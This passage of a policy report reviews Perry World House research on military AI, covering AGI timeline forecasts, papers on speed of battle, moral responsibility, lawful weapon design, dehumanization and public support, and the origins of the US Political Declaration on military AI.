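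Lifland and colleagues' main evidence did not exist when Perry World House ran its survey. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive forecast had given this a chance of under 4%. The estimate bears directly on self-improvement, which is part of Henry and Shattuck's definition of AGI. But METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, so the forecast depends heavily on an uncertain estimate.

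The leaders of Google DeepMind, another AI company, also expected AGI soon, although they defined it differently. Demis Hassabis expected it within two to three years, and meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower standard, "minimal AGI", for a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. In an interview, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later, which would include feats such as new scientific theories (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*).

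The Forecasting Research Institute found much longer timelines in April and May 2026. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and expected it in 2050 if it did arrive by then. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The survey defined AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the work in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

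The definition explains part of the gap, but these forecasters also had a record of underestimating AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd had argued for short timelines in March 2025, but found that even those forecasts had been too slow. These results make the shorter timelines in the 2025 survey look more plausible than they did at the time.

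Meeting one of the company leaders' definitions would not settle the survey's question, which was about something "widely recognized" as AGI. The institute's question was closer to the survey's, because it required most of its panel to agree that AGI existed. A system could meet Legg's definition in 2027 while experts still argued about the term. A participant who answered "never" might then be right about recognition but have badly underestimated the technology.

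## Papers by participants and the claimed effect on policy

Unlike the surveys and the anonymous summaries, the signed papers show how a named person got from evidence to a conclusion. They also include the research that Perry World House credits with influencing American policy on military AI.

### What participants published

Perry World House's *2019 Global Order Colloquium Thought Pieces* (2020) lists ten papers. The four on international security, by Missy Cummings, Erik Lin-Greenberg, Paul Scharre and Rebecca Slayton, became a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*. CNAS (2020), Scharre's think tank, gives the roundtable's date as 2 June 2020. The three on governance, by Elina Noor, Amandeep Singh Gill and Andrew Imbrie, appeared on the website of the journal *Survival*. Law professors wrote the other three: Rebecca Hamilton on values, Ellen Goodman on online platforms and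 Claire Finkelstein on responsibility.

In their introduction to *Policy Roundtable*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues repeat the doubtful claim that nearly 88% of participants expected an arms race. They add that "arms race" may be the wrong term.

In September 2025, a month before the security conference, Perry World House and the research organisation RAND published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume of five commissioned papers on competition to build AGI. Horowitz was one of the editors. They let each author define AGI, so papers that disagree are not always discussing the same thing.

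Eleven more thought pieces came out in November 2025 with Henry and Shattuck's report. Kevin Werbach wrote about cooperation between the United States and China, Keegan McBride about bureaucracy, Erica Lonergan about deterrence, Sarah Kreps about speed and accountability in combat, and Ariel Conn about the role of "everyone else" in responsible AI. Erin Dumbacher, Jon Lindsay and Alex Weisiger each wrote about AGI. The other three, on lawful design, human oversight and dehumanization, are discussed below.

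### Imaginary capabilities

Cummings argued that computers beat people at chess and Go because the possible moves are known, however many there are, but do badly when they have to judge an unfamiliar situation. Her example was a vision system that recognised a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in normal poses. When the vehicles were at odd angles, it mistook them for things like a punching bag, a parachute or a bobsled. She expected AI to be unreliable in war because war is full of unfamiliar situations.

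Cummings argued that a state could gain by pretending to have advanced AI, since its rivals might spend heavily on matching or countering it. Software is much harder to check than Cold War navies, whose ships were visible at sea and in port. People may also be secretly doing the work in an impressive demonstration, as they were behind some calendar-scheduling chatbots. She compared such pretence to the balloons that China uses as decoys for missile defences. She named no state that had wasted money on an imaginary AI threat. Her main evidence was commercial. Companies had spent over $100 billion on driverless cars, and none had shown it could keep one running without a safety driver.

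The technical claim is now out of date. Cummings wrote that very few military systems in use relied on AI, but six years later Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, cited Russian and Ukrainian drones that attacked without human oversight. Karnofsky (2025) pointed out that AI no longer has the stable, well-understood limits it once had. A government that has learned to look for exaggeration may now dismiss a real threat.

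But her point about rivals doesn't depend on AI being weak. If nobody knows where its limits are, a rival's claims are even harder to judge. In the RAND volume, Karl Mueller argues that leaders might attack a rival's AGI programme because they feared it would make a disarming strike possible, even if no such strike could work. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that racing makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Brundage's case is stronger, because Kreps's argument requires the race to be open as well as fast, and competitors have good reasons to keep secrets.

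James Fearon's paper in the same volume supports the 2025 consensus that nuclear deterrence will survive. He argues that an attacker couldn't rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys or vary its routines. Fearon worries more about AGI helping small groups to make biological or chemical weapons. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. This would make it easier to see what military AI a rival really had, though a state that was bluffing would have little reason to join.

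### Battle at machine speed

Scharre took a different lesson from games such as StarCraft and Dota 2, in which AI players had the same basic elements as their human opponents but did better through superior command and control. He thought AI could likewise help armed forces act faster and coordinate better, and that competition could push each side to automate until battle was too fast for humans to make decisions. Some Chinese scholars call this a "battlefield singularity".

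In the same paper, Scharre says that battlefield decisions will still require people because AI adapts poorly to surprises. Both claims can be true if, as he fears, competition makes militaries deploy systems before they are ready. Readiness is hard to test because a military can rehearse take-offs and aerial refuelling in peacetime, but not tactics that an enemy hasn't invented yet. A system that works perfectly in training may therefore fail in a war.

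Slayton's paper gives the real example of the Patriot missile system. Engineers designed what became the Patriot for air defence, where it ran for a few hours at a time. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US military used it against missiles and left it running for days, which exposed a timing error in the software. On 25 February, the day before the software patch arrived, a Patriot battery missed a missile that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers.

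The best reply to Scharre comes from Cummings's point about games. StarCraft has fixed rules, and a program can practise it endlessly, so success there doesn't show that the faster side would win a war. If the faster side makes worse decisions, speed may only make it lose sooner. Armed forces also change slowly, as Henry and Shattuck observe, and alliances are slower still. Lin-Greenberg noted that NATO's council, which then had 29 members, had to debate any use of force. To speed this up, he suggested agreeing the rules in advance and letting front-line commanders, or perhaps even machines, act on them. That would remove one of the main things slowing the process Scharre describes.

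Scharre's argument is more convincing for narrow jobs such as missile defence, where defenders may have only minutes and already depend on automation, than for a whole campaign, where there is usually time to think and more to lose from a bad decision.

### Who is responsible

The subtitle of *Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (Finkelstein, 2019) asks whether there is a problem at all. The philosopher Robert Sparrow popularised the argument that there is. *Does Terminator Have Rights?* (Robillard, 2025) summarises his argument in two premises. The first is that waging war requires that we can justly hold someone morally responsible for the enemy deaths we cause. The second is that with an autonomous weapon, we can't justly hold either the programmer or the commanding officer responsible. If both premises are true, it is wrong to use such weapons, however accurate they are.

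Himmelreich (2019) argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* that the second premise wrongly assumes commanders have no control over whether the weapon causes harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also concludes that autonomous AI leaves no gap in responsibility.

A 2019 panellist made a similar point by comparing AI to a pet tiger whose owner chose to let it out without choosing the victim. Finkelstein was on that panel and had written on the subject, but the report doesn't identify the speaker.

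The tiger is a good comparison when one person knowingly takes a risk, but an autonomous weapon may involve programmers, data suppliers, the officials who approved it and the commander who launched it. The other panellist's comparison, with factories polluting a river, allows for shared responsibility. But each factory knows it is polluting, whereas everyone involved with a weapon might take reasonable care and still contribute to a disaster. Strict liability, which some panellists favoured, would compensate the victims even then, but it wouldn't answer Sparrow's argument, which is about moral blame.

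Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, expects militaries to solve the problem in practice by writing rules about who is responsible for autonomous systems, as they already have for ship groundings and plane crashes. They probably will, but the rules could blame the wrong person. Slayton describes drone operators who mistook armed men on their way to a wedding for attackers. She thinks "operator error" is too simple an explanation, because the operators were following a procedure that assumed they could recognise distant threats in grainy video. Punishing them would have left that procedure in place.

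### Lawful design and human judgment

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon is lawful. In *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025), the engineer Zena Assaad and the international lawyer Jessica Dorsey argue that Lavender and Gospel, two decision-support systems that Israel has used in Gaza, could in principle pass such a review. They think the harm came mainly from how the military used the systems, which produced so many targets so quickly that the law became harder to follow. They base this on published reporting and give no figures of their own.

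A single review before deployment can also miss later changes, because machine-learning systems may keep changing in use and soldiers may find new uses for them. Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later adapted it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep" and think it should trigger a new review.

They want militaries to build legal requirements into all four stages of a system's life. Planners would identify the legal obligations at the start. Designers would make the system explainable and auditable, developers would test it against the relevant law, and operators would learn how it works and what they are accountable for. People would keep the authority to question or override its recommendations throughout the targeting process.

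Assaad and Dorsey's method would probably catch some bad systems, but it may not fix the problem they describe in Gaza. If a military ignores the law when it uses a system, a better design process won't necessarily stop it. They also concede that it may be technically impossible to build in safeguards for proportionality, the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. They go too far in claiming that systems made lawful by their method would also be reliable, since a lawful weapon can still work badly. The method also faces a legal obstacle because neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, although Assaad and Dorsey say the duty to review weapons is arguably customary law, which would bind both countries anyway.

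Kahn is more doubtful about the value of an override, arguing that putting a person in front of a machine gives a "false sense of security" because of automation bias. Sometimes human intervention makes things worse. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and the Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick. The pilot watches the launch and remains responsible but doesn't control the aircraft. Kahn sees this as a reason to require appropriate human judgment instead of constant control, and to focus on testing, training and doctrine.

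The catapult launch in Kahn's example is nearly the same every time, so the Navy can measure whether the computer does better than the pilot. It can't do that for choosing targets in a city where it has never fought, which is closer to the kind of task that Scharre said militaries couldn't rehearse. Kahn shows that human control can be harmful when a machine is known to perform well, but in the hardest military cases its performance is unproven.

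Her warning about oversight still holds in those cases. *Designing Lethal Decisions*, from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, also describes last-minute human overrides as the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat. If so, the important judgment comes earlier, when someone decides what the system may do and where. Assaad and Dorsey's stages would put a person in charge of that decision, so the two papers are more compatible than they first appear.

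### Dehumanization and public support

Paul Lushenko examined the common claim that drones and autonomous weapons make killing easier by making their targets seem less human. *Crimes of Dispassion* makes a version of this claim, arguing that such weapons continue a long history of degrading both the people killed and those who kill them. Lushenko thought nobody had properly tested whether this increases public support for using force.

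Lushenko distinguishes between describing people as animals, which arouses contempt or disgust, and reducing them to objects or data, which produces indifference. Either can happen with a drone that a person controls or with one that selects its own targets, which makes four combinations. To compare them, he and his co-authors ran a preregistered survey experiment, recording their plans in advance. They varied whether respondents learned about the targets of US drone strikes through words or pictures, and whether an operator or a machine made the decision. They surveyed representative samples of Americans and, because of the war in Gaza, Israelis. The paper gives no sample sizes or results. Lushenko expected pictures that reduced people to objects to have more effect than words that described them as animals.

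*The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that expectation. It links support for violence between groups to open dehumanization, which seems closer to calling people animals than to showing them as shapes on a screen.

Lushenko's team had already run experiments that varied the target's skin colour, location, sex and gender role. None of these made much difference to support for drone strikes. Support was highest in the control groups, which received no such details. Lushenko suggests that people become less willing to approve a strike as they learn more about the target. Another possible explanation is that respondents who knew nothing about the target imagined an obvious terrorist.

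Even a clear result would settle only part of the argument, because treating a person as a data point might be wrong whether or not it changes public opinion. Support also varies a lot by country and context. According to the survey figures in Horowitz and colleagues' introduction, opposition to autonomous weapons was 74% in South Korea, 72% in Germany and 52% in the United States. In a later talk, *Military and Public Attitudes for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, Lushenko (2026) described a "trust paradox" in which people often endorse military AI they don't much trust, partly because they expect it to be useful. Opinion polls may therefore be a poor guide to whether people think a weapon is safe.

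### The Political Declaration

Henry and Shattuck cite one policy as evidence of the centre's influence, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. They write that it "emerged out of conversations" from Perry World House's research. The declaration is a non-binding set of guidelines that the United States issued in February 2023 and invited other countries to endorse.

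Most of the public evidence for this claim comes from Krueger's profile of Michael Horowitz. She writes that he drafted the declaration while at the Pentagon and that, by his account, the idea originated at Penn. In the words she quotes, Horowitz makes a more modest claim, that "one of the sources" was an article he had written at Perry World House with a former Penn undergraduate.

The former undergraduate is presumably Kahn. The article is probably their 2021 piece in *The Washington Quarterly* on confidence-building measures, which Henry and Shattuck cite elsewhere in the report. Perry World House also lists an article on the same subject by Horowitz, Kahn and Casey Mahoney in the journal *Orbis*. Mahoney had co-written the report on the 2019 colloquium and is therefore a personal link between that conference and the research.

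But similar ideas were developing elsewhere, as a panel discussion in CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021) makes clear:

- In 2012 the Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapons. Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research told the panel that publishing it had put the United States ahead on transparency. Krueger dates Horowitz's work on an early directive to 2013, which is too late for the original version of this one.
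- In 2020 the Pentagon adopted principles for its use of AI. Vignard saw these and the directive as "building blocks" for work with allies and other countries.
- In early 2021 Horowitz and Scharre published a report on confidence-building measures for AI. They did so through CNAS, with money from Carnegie Corporation, which also funded the Perry World House conferences.
- In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, recommended several such measures. Horowitz was pleased to find some of his and Scharre's ideas among them. Both men had been consultants to the commission.

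Horowitz also told the panel that he was sceptical of formal arms control for AI and preferred transparency, common standards and "rules of the road". A voluntary declaration fits that approach well. He joined the Pentagon a year later and could put the approach into practice there.

The evidence for Horowitz's personal influence is fairly strong, although it comes mainly from him and his university's alumni magazine. Other officials must have had a say too, since Bonnie Jenkins of the State Department announced the declaration in The Hague. The research probably contributed, but it's hard to separate the effect of the articles he wrote at Penn from that of his work for CNAS and the commission. He might have brought much the same ideas to the Pentagon without Perry World House.

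The case that the conferences themselves influenced policy is the weakest. The 2025 conference came too late to do so, and the recommendations from 2019 didn't deal specifically with autonomous weapons. Even the introduction to the 2020 roundtable, by Horowitz, Kahn and Christian Ruhl, doesn't propose confidence-building measures between rivals, though it recommends safer systems, better training and common standards among allies. Conversations at the colloquium may still have shaped the later articles, but neither Krueger nor Henry and Shattuck identify any that did.

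According to Krueger, 58 countries had endorsed the declaration by 27 November 2024, including the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Germany and Israel. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had not. That count dates from the end of the Biden administration and doesn't show the declaration's standing in 2026. By then, the Trump administration was discussing military AI with China directly. Kahn still cited the declaration in November 2025 as an example of international concern about automation bias.

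The number of endorsements is also a poor measure of how armed forces behave. Israel endorsed the declaration, yet its use of AI in Gaza is Assaad and Dorsey's main example of what goes wrong. Some of that use may have come before the endorsement.
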